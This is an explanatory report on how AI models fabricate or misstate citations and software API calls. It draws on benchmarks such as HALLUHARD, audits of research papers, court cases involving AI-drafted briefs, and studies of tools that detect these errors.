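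| Denny and colleagues | 113,588 references, computing education | yes, if the paper is in the publisher's library | 30 |
| İlter | 9,281 references, 50 AI surveys | rarely | 13 |

İlter's program accepted any reference whose title was at least 85% similar to a real one, and compared authors only for the rest. The 0.14% rate is therefore also a poor measure of how often real papers appear with false authors.

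### Invented references in search indexes

An existence check is reliable only if the index lists only real works. Google Scholar also has entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists, so an invented work can get an entry once a published paper cites it. Authors who find the entry may copy it, which adds another citation. Zhao and colleagues found that such entries have multiplied since 2024 in all four of their archives, and *HalluCitation Matters* warns that authors may copy them from Google Scholar or a reference manager in good faith.

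*Compound Deception* describes a NeurIPS paper that cited "Neuralrgb-d: Neural representations for depth estimation and scene mapping", which does not exist. The identical reference had already appeared in the first version of an endoscopy preprint, whose authors later corrected it. *Compound Deception* suggests that a language model learned the reference from its training data and repeated it. An author could also have copied it by hand, and nothing in the reference shows which happened.

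A title in an index used to be good evidence that somebody had published the work, but now it may only mean that somebody cited it. Some entirely fabricated references therefore also pass an existence check when the index is contaminated with fake citations.

Zhao and colleagues' own audit has this weakness. To avoid flagging obscure but real works, it accepted a title if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it. An invented title would also pass once enough papers had cited it, so the audit would miss more as the problem grew. *HalluCitation Matters* used a stricter rule and treated a work as nonexistent if a search found only the paper citing it. This rule catches an invented reference when it first appears, but may miss it once a second paper repeats it.

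### False alarms

Programs that look for faulty references also flag many sound ones. Badalova and Mayr ran five free tools on 71 sound references and 33 faulty ones from three documents. Each tool wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of the sound ones. HalluCiteChecker flagged the fewest, 20, but missed 15 faulty references. RefChecker missed only one faulty reference but flagged 36 sound ones.

*CiteAudit* is a much larger test, with 6,475 real references and 2,967 fake ones. Most of the fakes are real references with altered details, such as a replaced technical term in the title, an added co-author or a changed year. The other 467 came from actual manuscripts. GPT-5.2 flagged none of the 3,586 real references copied from clean database records, but it flagged 1,379 (48%) of the 2,889 taken from manuscripts and scholarly websites. GPTZero's checker flagged 47% of that second set. A tool that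 does well on clean records may therefore be unusable on the reference lists that people actually write.

The best system in that test, the authors' own, caught 95% of the real-world fakes and wrongly flagged 5.2% of the sound references. Because fabrication is rare, even that error rate can make most flags false alarms. If the system performed equally well on the 9,012 references that İlter could check, it would catch about 12 of the 13 fabrications but also flag about 464 sound references, so only about one flag in 40 would be right.

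İlter's withdrawn audit had faults besides the run-together identifiers described earlier. Of the 939 references it flagged, 208 matched nothing in the papers' reference lists and were probably pieces of tables and captions, and 33 had an identifier cut short. The program also failed to read any references from 16 of the 50 papers, and those 16 contained nine of the 13 real fabrications.

The record used to check a reference can also be wrong. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose authors seemed not to match the publisher's database. In 229 cases, the largest group, the reference was correct in the printed paper but garbled in the database.

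A paper with several suspicious references is more likely to contain a fabricated one. *HalluCitation Matters* checked 2,950 papers by hand, each with at least one title that its program could not match. It found fabricated references in 5% of the papers with one unmatched title, 61% of those with four, and all ten of those with nine or more. Reading errors tend to be scattered across papers, so several unmatched titles in one paper are less likely to be chance. The number of unmatched titles doesn't help identify most of the affected papers, because about two thirds of them had only one or two.

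### Penalties

Conferences and publishers have begun to punish fabricated references. Badalova and Mayr report that more than 100 papers accepted for the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) cited non-existent work, and that the organisers issued a statement on rejecting such papers without review. The Association for Computing Machinery, a major publisher of computer science research, says that problems caused by authors' use of AI may lead to retraction. Denny and colleagues describe long bans that arXiv has proposed for authors who submit fabricated references, and The Decoder reports that arXiv has already introduced some sanctions.

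Journals have done less about papers already published. When Topaz and colleagues finished their audit in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on over 98% of the affected papers. Two former medical journal editors, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, argued in a commentary that a paper with a hallucinated reference should be retracted. Topaz disagreed, telling Retraction Watch that a correction may be fairer when one or two fabricated references are incidental to the findings. That may well be the case for many of the affected papers, since 91% had only one or two. Retraction would suit a paper like the one on bladder surgery, which had 18 fabricated references out of 30.

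*HalluCitation Matters* opposes automatic penalties because an author may have copied a bad reference from a source that seemed reliable. This objection is strongest for mixed references, since databases and people also get author names wrong. One of the surveys that İlter checked credits a *Nature* feature by Stokel-Walker and Van Noorden to "Jo, A." İlter suspects that software harvesting the page mistook the credit for the illustrator, Pawel Jońca, for the byline.

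## Real sources cited for things they do not say

Fan and colleagues used HALLUHARD, the benchmark that supplied the SimpleQA example, to measure on a large scale how often models cite real sources for claims those sources do not support.

### Claims judged against the full text

HALLUHARD has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. After the tested model answers, a second language model plays the user and asks a follow-up question based on the conversation. This happens twice, so each conversation has three turns. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources in the text for factual claims.

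GPT-5-mini wrote the research questions from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023. Half of the papers had 5 to 30 citations, and the rest had more than 1,000. Fan and colleagues chose older papers so that they would be in the tested models' training data. One question is how survival analysis, the statistics of how long it takes for an event to happen, handles people who had not yet had the event when the study ended.

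A program then extracts the claims that cite a source and picks five at random from each answer. With 100 three-turn conversations, this gives at most 1,500 claims per model in each subject. The judge, also a language model, searches for the cited source, opens web pages and PDFs, and keeps up to about 1,500 words of the most relevant text. It checks each claim for two kinds of failure. A *reference failure* means that the citation is missing or wrong, and a *content-grounding failure* means that the cited source does not support the whole claim. A claim with either failure counts as a hallucination.

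### What web search repairs

Fan and colleagues ran two models with and without web search. On research questions, search gave both models much better references, but its effect on the claims attached to those references differed greatly between the models.

| Share of claims | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 thinking | GPT-5.2 thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference failed | 38.6% | 7.0% | 28.1% | 6.4% |
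| Hallucinated, for either reason | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Sound reference but unsupported claim | 45.4% | 22.6% | 47.2% | 46.2% |
| Unsupported, among claims with a sound reference | 74% | 24% | 66% | 49% |

The last two rows are calculated from the first two using the formula for claims that pass a check. With search on, a reader who looked up every reference and kept only the sound ones would still be misled by about one claim in four from Opus 4.5 and about one in two from GPT-5.2.

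Search lowered GPT-5.2's hallucination rate by 22.7 percentage points, and 21.7 of those points came from better references. The share of its claims that misdescribed a correctly cited source hardly changed, though that share halved for Opus 4.5. The claims written with search differed from those written without it, so we can't tell from these figures whether search corrected any particular error. But GPT-5.2's results show that a model can cite better references with little improvement in how accurately it describes them.

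The published content-grounding rates can't replace the third row of the table. Fan and colleagues give 51.6% for GPT-5.2 with search, but that figure includes claims whose references had also failed. Almost all claims with a bad reference also had a content failure, as expected, since a claim with no identifiable source has nothing to support it. At most 1.5% of all claims had a bad reference and no content failure.

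GPT-5.2 may have done poorly partly because the models couldn't open PDFs from the links they retrieved, and many research papers are available mainly as PDFs. A model that can't open a paper can still find its title and perhaps its abstract, cite it correctly, and fill in details it hasn't seen. The judge could read the PDFs, so it caught details the model couldn't check. A model with a working PDF reader might do much better.

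The same limit may explain part of the gap between the two models. Claude Opus 4.5 cited encyclopedia articles far more often, while GPT more often retrieved research papers. Models can read encyclopedia articles in full because they are ordinary web pages, so Claude may have done better partly by relying on easier sources. Even a well-supported encyclopedia citation is less useful to a reader who needs the original research.

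The judge's errors could also widen the gap. Its verdicts on content differed from the human labels for about one claim in eight, on a sample of only ten answers. It will reject a sound claim if it misses the relevant passage, which is more likely in a long paper than on an encyclopedia page. The 49% for GPT-5.2 may therefore be somewhat too high, but the judge's errors could explain most of it only if the judge were much less accurate than it was in the test.

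Results on medical guidelines were close to those on research papers. On the guidelines, search cut the hallucination rate from 85.6% to 29.2% for Opus 4.5 and from 74.0% to 48.8% for GPT-5.2 thinking. Without search, all 15 model configurations had hallucination rates of at least 75% on research questions, and the smallest model, GPT-5-nano, reached 96.9%.

The hallucination rate also rose over the three turns in every subject that requires citations. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own earlier mistakes. Among the seven models they checked on research questions, 4% to 20% of the wrong references from the first turn reappeared in a later turn. A reference that appears several times in a conversation is therefore no more trustworthy than one that appears once.

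These models all date from 2025, and several generations have followed, so the exact rates are out of date. The method of separating the two kinds of failure would work equally well on newer models.

### Agents that write long reports

In May 2026, Onweller and colleagues tested somewhat newer models as research agents that search the web and write long reports with links. A program split each report into sentences, paired each sentence with its citation, and tested whether the link opened. A language model judged whether the linked page was on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the sentence's facts.

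| Model | Link opens | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

For each of the 11 commercial models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of the cited pages were relevant, but the share of claims those pages supported ranged from 39% to 77%. The three open-source models produced a report with citations in only 17% to 40% of attempts, and the pages they cited supported between 24% and 51% of the claims.

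Checking that a cited page is on the right topic helps only a little more than checking that it exists. If a reader discarded every citation that led to an off-topic page, the share of citations that support their claims would rise from 48% to about 51% for GPT-5.4, and from 77% to about 80% for Opus 4.5. Most of the unsupported claims cite a page on the right subject, so they look sound to anyone who opens the link and skims.

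The results agree fairly well with HALLUHARD's. With search, 70% of Opus 4.5's claims about research and 47% of GPT-5.2's passed both of HALLUHARD's tests. Here, 77% of Opus 4.5's claims and 59% of GPT-5.2's were supported. Opus 4.5 was about 20 points ahead both times, even though the questions, the judges and perhaps the models' settings were different.

The newer models did worse than the ones they replaced. Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2. Larger models weren't reliably better either. The small Claude Haiku 4.5 beat the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 17 points, whereas in HALLUHARD the larger models in each family hallucinated less. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because each model probably answered about 30 questions. The paper reports 130, but every model's rate of producing a usable report is a multiple of one thirtieth,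 such as 83.3% or 96.7%, and 130 questions can't give those percentages.

### More searches, fewer supported claims

Onweller and colleagues also varied how many times an agent could use its search tools. Link and topic scores stayed above 92%, but the share of supported claims fell.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: claims supported | Claude Opus 4.6: claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
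| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The average fall is 42 percentage points. Onweller and colleagues attribute it to information overload, because an agent that has collected many passages is more likely to mix up which passage each fact came from. Opus 4.6's steady decline, which then levels off, fits that explanation. GPT-5.4's results are harder to explain this way, because more than half of its loss came between 2 and 10 calls and most of the rest between 100 and 150, with little change in between.

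The starting points may also be unreliable. Onweller and colleagues don't report how many claims lie behind each percentage, and 78.6% and 80.0% could be as few as 11 of 14 claims and 4 of 5. An agent that makes two searches will usually write a short report with few citations, while one that makes 150 may write a longer report with more specific claims, which are harder to support whatever the state of the agent's memory. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

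Onweller and colleagues report that models that give more citations tend to have fewer that hold up. Rao and colleagues looked for the same pattern in dead links and found it only in part. GPT-5.1 gave 46 links per question and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 11, and GPT-5.1's links were about twice as likely to be dead (8.5% against 4.2%). But Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gave 28 links per question, had the highest rate of dead links of the three, at 9.4%.

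### How strict scoring lowers the rates

In Onweller and colleagues' evaluation, a claim fails if the page contradicts it or does not mention it, or if the judge is uncertain. A low support rate can therefore reflect claims the judge could not settle as well as false ones. The standard for passing is lenient, because a claim only has to be consistent with the page. The researchers reviewed 50 to 100 verdicts by hand to adjust the judge, but they don't report how often it agreed with them afterwards.

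The second choice is to apply a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. Suppose a paragraph has three sentences of background about a company, followed by a sales figure with a link. The program treats these as four claims and checks each against the linked page. If the page contains only the sales figure, the agent scores one out of four, though many readers would take the link to cover only the last sentence. The rule makes some sense, because writers often put one citation after several sentences that depend on it. But it penalises agents that mix their own commentary with cited facts, and longer reports may well contain more of that commentary.

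The third is how much of the page the judge reads. The relevance judge received only 5,000 characters of each page, or about two printed pages. The paper doesn't specify whether the support judge worked from the same extract, but if it did, it would have rejected every claim whose evidence came further down.

Other tests give higher rates of support. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 100 research tasks from which Onweller and colleagues took some of their questions. It found that the cited page supported the statement in roughly three quarters to nine tenths of citations from the commercial research agents of the time. Those were different agents, but the counting method probably matters too. *DeepResearch Bench* counts only statements that a report links to a page, so a sentence with no citation doesn't lower the score.

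In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) show how large that difference can be within a single system. They measured the reports of AI-Q, an open-source research system from Nvidia, in two ways on 50 of the same tasks. Citation precision, the share of citations that are relevant to their sentence, was 87.6%. Citation recall, the share of sentences needing support that have it, was only 64.5%. Only recall counts claims that nothing in the report supports. A reader who clicks on the links in such a report will mostly find relevant pages, but will be unable to confirm about a third of the sentences that need support.

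### Where the error enters

When a support check fails, the agent may have invented the claim, or it may have found the claim in one source and cited another. The check alone can't distinguish the two. Hirsch and colleagues separated these cases in AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, the top three open-source systems on the *DeepResearch Bench* leaderboard in May 2026.

Each system divides its work among several agents, which are separate runs of a language model with their own instructions. Searchers condense web pages, researchers turn the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. In MS-Agent, a reporter also drafts the chapters. Facts or citations can get lost as they pass from one agent to the next.

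To find the source of an error, Hirsch and colleagues start from an unsupported sentence in the final report and work backwards:

1. They test whether the sentence follows from the material that the agent received. If it doesn't, they label it a hallucination.
2. If it does, they test whether the agent relied on material that had no citation, left out the citation altogether, or gave citations that cover only part of the sentence. These are citation mistakes.
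3. If the agent did nothing wrong, they repeat the test on the agent that supplied the material.

On 50 sentences, this method and human annotators chose the same label 76% of the time. On 20 research tasks, it gave very different results for the three systems.

| System | Sentences supported by their citations | Errors that began with the orchestrator | Errors that were hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
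| AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% | about 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | about 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

MS-Agent had a far smaller share of supported sentences than AI-Q, but most of its errors were citation mistakes, and some of its citations pointed to the reporter's internal notes instead of a source. Combining the first and last columns gives a rough estimate of how many sentences contained something the agents had made up: 13% for AI-Q, 8% for MS-Agent and 88% for TrajectoryKit. These figures underestimate mixed fabrication because they leave out true statements credited to the wrong source, which Hirsch and colleagues count as citation mistakes.

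TrajectoryKit's typical error was a simple mixed fabrication, in which the orchestrator attached a precise, invented statistic to a real source that didn't contain it. Although TrajectoryKit uses a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, for all its agents, its reports scored about as well as MS-Agent's on the benchmark's measure of overall quality. This error evidently doesn't lower that score much.

The 84.7% for AI-Q's orchestrator should be read with care. When Hirsch and colleagues sampled sentences from each agent separately, the orchestrator made mistakes in 31% of them and the researcher in 71%. The results differ partly because the final report leaves out much of what the researcher writes, and partly because the tracing method starts with the last agent and stops at the first fault it finds. If the researcher invents a fact and the orchestrator then drops the citation for it, only the orchestrator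 gets the blame.

Agents that handled one document at a time made by far the fewest mistakes. MS-Agent's searchers, which summarise single pages, made mistakes in about 0.9% of sentences, even though they run on GPT-5 nano, from the same family as the weakest model in HALLUHARD. AI-Q's searchers, which summarise all the results of a search together, made mistakes in 62%. The two systems use different models, which may explain part of the difference, but the comparison suggests that even a weak model can accurately report a single page it is given. It also gives some support to the idea that combining many sources separates facts from their citations.

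Hirsch and colleagues acted on this finding by giving AI-Q's orchestrator the original web page extracts instead of the researchers' notes. Citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7% and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%, while the quality of the reports did not really change. Each recall figure has a standard error of about four points, so the gain in recall may be partly due to chance.

### Legal answers

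Search helped much less on legal questions than on research questions. In HALLUHARD, it lowered the hallucination rate of Opus 4.5 from 44.8% to 33.0%, while the rate for GPT-5.2 thinking went from 33.5% to 35.6%, a rise that could be chance. More time to reason helped GPT-5.2 more than search did, though unevenly. Without search, it hallucinated on 46.4% of legal claims with reasoning off, 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. The reasoning setting made almost no difference for Opus 4.5.

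Fan and colleagues publish the split between reference and content failures only for research questions, so the formula can't be applied to law. But they report that content failures were far more common than reference failures in every subject they tested. The legal judge also fails a citation for any wrong detail, so some of these hallucinations are small errors in citing a real case.

The models did better on law than on research without search, perhaps because many of the law questions come from bar examinations and ask about settled rules. One asks whether a witness may testify that, the night before an alleged assault, the defendant spoke of leaving to visit his mother a thousand miles away. The rule that answers this question appears many times in textbooks and judgments, whereas the details of a research paper may appear only in that paper.

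Two hundred of the 250 legal questions come from an earlier study, *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), which tested commercial tools that search a database of real cases and statutes before they answer. Some sellers had advertised such tools as a cure for invented citations. *Hallucination-Free?* called an answer "misgrounded" if it cited a source that did not support it. Counting false and misgrounded answers, the tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. Those tools date from 2024, so the rates are mainly of historical interest, but the study showed early on that searching a database of real cases does not prevent false claims about them.

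### A correction that removed only the quotation marks

Court records, including those in Charlotin's database, are useful for showing what happens after someone finds an error. They can't establish an error rate, because they include only the errors that someone noticed.

In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, a Delaware dispute, the plaintiffs filed a brief on 22 January 2026. Five days later the defendants pointed out that it contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented statements of law. According to the order by Vice Chancellor Will (2026), the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted the next day that he had used a generative AI tool to revise the text and had not checked the citations before filing. He also filed a corrected brief, which removed the quotation marks from the erroneous statements but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

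One of these concerned *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, a real Delaware decision from 2002. The corrected brief cited it for the principle that people who run an organisation almost always have a personal financial stake in line with its interests. Will did not find that principle in *Perconti*, which deals with the use of corporate funds for personal benefit.

The correction removed the quotation marks, which made the error harder to find. A text search can expose an invented quotation, but checking the same sentence as a paraphrase requires reading the judgment and understanding what it decided.

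The lawyer then insisted that the authorities cited in the corrected brief "are real" and "support the arguments advanced". An existence check tests the first claim and a support check tests the second, which was untrue for at least *Perconti*. Will's order of 1 July required the lawyer to explain why he had removed the quotation marks but kept the flawed statements of law, and to say whether he had personally read the judgments when he made the correction. It also rejected his complaint that the defendants should have discussed the errors with him before telling the court.

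On 13 November, the court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 himself and did not penalise his firm, Brinsa (2026) reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*. According to Brinsa, the lawyer had chaired the firm's subcommittee on AI and was running its trial of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool, which he used to help draft and shorten the arguments. He had left a junior lawyer and a paralegal to check the citations. The firm had a policy on AI and had trained more than 200 employees, but this evidently did not ensure that anybody compared the brief with the cases.

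The same judge had heard a similar defence a year earlier in *An v. Archblock*, a letter opinion published by the Delaware Courts (2025). The petitioner maintained that the cases he had cited were "directly relevant and on point". The judge said this was untrue, denied his motion, and required him to certify any use of generative AI in later filings.

Brinsa describes the same kind of error by a US federal prosecutor, whose filing contained fabricated quotations and misstated what cases had decided. When the court asked for an explanation, he said he had filed a draft by mistake and did not disclose that the errors came from an AI tool. The Justice Department's Office of Professional Responsibility found that he had knowingly violated his duty of candour to the court.

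### How often people misreport their sources

People also cite sources for things that are not in them, and researchers in medicine have measured how often. They call any statement that misreports the work it cites a "quotation error", even without quotation marks. Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, pooled earlier studies and found errors in about 25% of statements that cited a source, with major errors in about 12%. Their update, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (2025), covers more studies and reports errors in about 17%, with major errors in 8%.

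With search, 24% of the claims that Opus 4.5 made with a sound reference were unsupported, which is close to the older human figure and somewhat above the newer one. GPT-5.2's rate was 49%, two to three times as high as either human figure. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from published journal articles, whose authors chose what to cite, usually in their own field, and had reviewers and editors to catch mistakes. The models answered a stranger's questions on any subject, and nobody reviewed their answers.

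The medical studies also separate a slightly wrong number from a claim that the source contradicts, while HALLUHARD marks both as failures without recording which is which. Its results therefore don't show how many of a model's unsupported claims would count as major errors. If the proportion were the same as in medical journals, about half of them would.

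## Real software functions used in ways that do not work

Someone checking a claim about software can run the code, which isn't possible for a claim about a research paper or court case. Running the code exposes many false claims about real functions, but not all of them.

Programmers rely on libraries, which are collections of ready-made functions. A library's API (application programming interface) is the set of functions and other named parts that outside code can use. To call a function, a program gives the function's name and its *arguments*, the values it should work on. The function's *signature* lists the arguments it accepts and often their types, such as text or whole numbers. A call is correct only if the function accepts the arguments and does what the programmer wants with them. A call to a real function can fail either condition. Invented packages, the subject of *The Range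 Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), are by contrast entirely made up.

### Two calls at each level of checking

JSON is a text format for data, and `json.loads` turns JSON text into Python objects. Standard JSON doesn't allow comments, so a programmer whose files contain some might want `json.loads(s, ignore_comments=True)`, which Fan and colleagues give as an example of an invented argument. Looking up the function confirms that it exists, and checking its signature doesn't reveal the error, because the signature allows any extra named arguments. It allows them because programmers can supply their own decoder, the component that interprets the text, and `json.loads` passes the extra arguments to whichever decoder is used. The standard decoder doesn't accept `ignore_comments`, so Python stops with an error when it runs the line. The call would work with a custom decoder that accepted the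 argument.

The second example is `url.strip("https://")`, a plausible but incorrect way to remove "https://" from the front of a web address. `strip` treats its argument as a set of characters (h, t, p, s, the colon and the slash) and removes any of them from both ends until it reaches a character outside the set. It correctly turns `https://example.com` into `example.com`, but it also turns `https://spot.com` into `ot.com` and `https://example.net` into `example.ne`. The correct call is `url.removeprefix("https://")`.

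| Check | `json.loads(s, ignore_comments=True)` | `url.strip("https://")` |
|---|---|---|
| Is the function in the library? | passes | passes |
| Does the call fit the signature? | passes | passes |
| Does it run on `{}` or `https://example.com`? | fails with an error | passes, with the right answer |
| Does it give the right answer for `https://spot.com`? | (not applicable) | fails, with `ot.com` |

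Running the first call once reveals the error, because the function doesn't accept what the call passes to it. The second call relies on the function doing something it doesn't do, so a tester will notice the error only by choosing an address that reveals it and knowing the right answer.

### How often models make these errors

HALLUHARD's coding questions cover Python, R, Scala and Elixir. One asks for five Scala libraries that implement a particular method of keeping a group of computers in step. Fan and colleagues used GPT-5-mini, with web search, to check 600 answers per model, each in full, for three kinds of error: instructions to install something that doesn't exist, imports of packages or functions that don't exist, and calls that use invented functions or arguments. A single error failed the whole answer.

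| Model | Answers with an error, all four languages | Python only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 71.0% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36.8% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 32.2% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking with search | 15.8% | 11.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.5% | 52.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.2% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 25.7% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 29.0% | 22.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48.3% | 35.3% |
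| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.7% | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 74.6% | 59.7% |

These are shares of answers, not of calls, and one answer can contain dozens of calls, so they can't be compared with the rates for research claims. All the models date from 2025.

Faulty function calls were more common than faulty imports or installation commands. Fan and colleagues suggest this is because function names appear all over the web, while the details of what a function does often appear only in its full documentation. The same reasoning would explain why models get a paper's title right and its findings wrong. But faulty calls include both invented functions and invented arguments to real ones, so we can't tell how many of the errors mixed real and false details.

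Fan and colleagues tested two models with web search. Search halved the error rate on coding questions for GPT-5.2 thinking. The rate for Opus 4.5, which had gained more from search on research questions, rose by about three points, but that could be chance. Unlike in the other subjects, errors in coding became rarer as a conversation went on, probably because the follow-up questions narrowed from building a whole program to fixing one function.

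The judge never ran any code, and Fan and colleagues compared its verdicts with human verdicts only on research and legal claims, so its accuracy on code is unknown. It could easily miss a mistake like the `strip` call, which looks correct and works on the most obvious example.

### Earlier studies of methods, arguments and private code

Older studies separate function names from arguments more clearly, though the models they tested are now mainly of historical interest. In *Identifying and Mitigating API Misuse in Large Language Models*, Zhuo, He and colleagues (2025) took 3,000 calls from real Python programs and 3,000 from real Java programs. They hid either the name of the method (a function that belongs to an object) or its arguments, and had StarCoder-7B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and GitHub Copilot fill the gap. Two of the researchers classified a sample of the answers that differed from the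 original code.

Qwen2.5-Coder matched the original most often, but still differed from it on 19.8% of the Python arguments. Of the differing answers in the sample, 23.0% contained something invented, which is roughly 4.6% of all the calls. The same calculation gives 4.3% for Python method names, and about 12% for arguments and 10% for names in Java. This model therefore invented something in the arguments of real methods about as often as it did in method names.

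The category of invented arguments is broad, however. In one of the Java examples, the model passed `navigation_main_menu_titles` to a real method when the program's list was named `navigation_main_titles`. The method does accept an argument there, but that value doesn't exist. Zhuo and colleagues also have a category for real methods that do the wrong job, which made up between 24% and 30% of the Python method answers they examined. One example is using NumPy's `abs`, which makes each number in a list positive, instead of a function that computes the length of a vector. The call to `strip` would also belong in this category.

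Models seem much more likely to hallucinate calls to an API they are less familiar with. *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested four small models on 200 pieces of code from an internal Huawei project. On average, the models hallucinated 12.75% of calls to outside libraries and 85.25% of calls to the project's own functions. Public code contains many examples of the outside libraries but none of a private project. Even when the prompt listed the valid functions, the models got 44% of the project's calls wrong.

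In one example that Chen and colleagues took from a public project, the correct call was `reaction.willReact()`, but the model wrote `getReact()`, which doesn't exist. The guess was sensible, because many programmers start such names with "get". Chen and colleagues reduced errors of this kind by preventing the model from writing any name that the project doesn't define, which works much like an existence check built into the writing process. Their method enforced only whether a call had arguments, not which ones, so a real function with the wrong arguments could still get through.

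*A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) also concludes that private code makes hallucination more likely, and that the lack of public data makes it harder to detect. Detection is harder for an outside checker that relies on web search, but a checker inside the company can consult the project's source code, which defines every function and what it does.

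### Errors that reach finished code

In *AI-Generated Code Issues*, Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) found evidence of quality problems in 230 commits (saved changes to a program) in which programmers wrote that they were fixing a fault caused by an AI tool, 453 exchanges in which ChatGPT or its user acknowledged a coding mistake, and 185 passages from interviews with 20 people who use such tools.

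| Error | Commits | Conversations | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function or attribute does not exist | 15 | 47 | 6 |
| Real function, wrong arguments | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| Real function, wrong one for the task | 8 | 23 | 5 |

Invented functions and attributes were about four times as common as wrong arguments in the conversations, but the two were equally common in the commits. This may be because invented functions fail as soon as someone runs the code, so the user complains and the error never reaches the project, while wrong arguments more often go unnoticed until later.

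One weakness of the comparison is that a single conversation can contribute the same error several times. In one, ChatGPT replaced a nonexistent method with others that also failed, and eventually returned to a version with the original problem. Another weakness is that the commits cover 17 tools, while the conversations cover only ChatGPT. Neither source can give an error rate, because both include only mistakes that somebody noticed and wrote about.

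One program called `keyboard.is_pressed(20)` to detect the Caps Lock key. The function exists and accepts a number, but the argument is wrong because 20 stands for the T key in that library. Checking names and types would not find the mistake, and a test would find it only if it involved pressing one of the two keys.

A program can contain its own support check. In another case, Copilot updated a script to download version 3.5.2 of OpenSSL, a widely used security library, instead of 3.5.1. The new version was real, but Copilot also changed the checksum, a long code that the script uses to confirm that it has received the right file, to an invalid value. The script would have downloaded the correct file, rejected it and stopped, which is much safer than carrying on with a wrong result.

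Tufano and colleagues advise programmers to check that the function exists, that the types match, and that the call suits its purpose. The last check requires knowing the purpose, which may not be clear from the code alone.

### Checking calls against signatures and documentation

A type checker compares each call with the function's recorded signature without running the program, which is a form of *static analysis*. Java's compiler does something similar before a program can run, but Python normally checks a call only when it runs that line, so Python programmers use separate tools such as Mypy and Pyright.

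Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, tested static analysis tools on Python code from six models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3. The tools caught between 14% and 85% of errors in how the code used libraries, depending on the model and task set, though sometimes for the wrong reason. In a sample from DS-1000, a set of data-science tasks, Mypy and Pyright together flagged 56.7% of the errors, but only 37.6% for the right reason. After examining 600 errors by hand, the researchers estimated that even an ideal static analysis tool could catch at most 48.5% to 77% of errors, depending on the task set.

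One error the tools missed was a call to NumPy's `random.choice`, which picks items at random from a list. The model gave it a list of pairs, but the function accepts only a flat list. A type checker can enforce only what is written in a function's signature, and this signature didn't include that restriction. The catch-all parameter in `json.loads` creates the same problem.

The study also excludes errors like the one with `strip`. Its researchers identified library errors by running the code and looking for four kinds of error message, so they didn't count calls that ran but gave a wrong answer. The 77% is therefore an upper limit for calls that crash. The limit for all false claims about functions must be lower, unless the tools are unexpectedly good at catching silent errors.

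Tileria, Pârțachi and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Inspector*, built a checker that uses a library's official documentation. They had two models, Qwen2.5 and Codestral, update 51 pieces of Android code that used outdated functions. The checker works in three steps:

1. It converts the documentation into a table of every class, constant and method, including methods that a class inherits from another.
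2. It breaks the model's code into its parts and looks up each name.
3. In a chain of calls such as `f.g().h()`, it works out what type of object `f` is, confirms that this type has a method `g`, finds what `g` returns, and then looks for `h` on that.

The third step matters because a name can be real but belong to something else. In one update, the model had to build an object that describes a sound. It used a constant, `CONTENT_TYPE_STREAM`, that doesn't exist, and a method, `setStreamType`, that the documentation lists only for a different class. A search for the method's name alone would have found a match.

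Everything the checker flagged was a real hallucination. It found 73% of the faulty updates from Qwen2.5 and 90% of those from Codestral. Most of those it missed had arguments of the wrong type, or used a real method's name with arguments that the method doesn't take. The table records which arguments each method takes, but the checker compares only names and return types. It therefore checks thoroughly whether a method exists, but tends to miss fabrications that mix real and false details.

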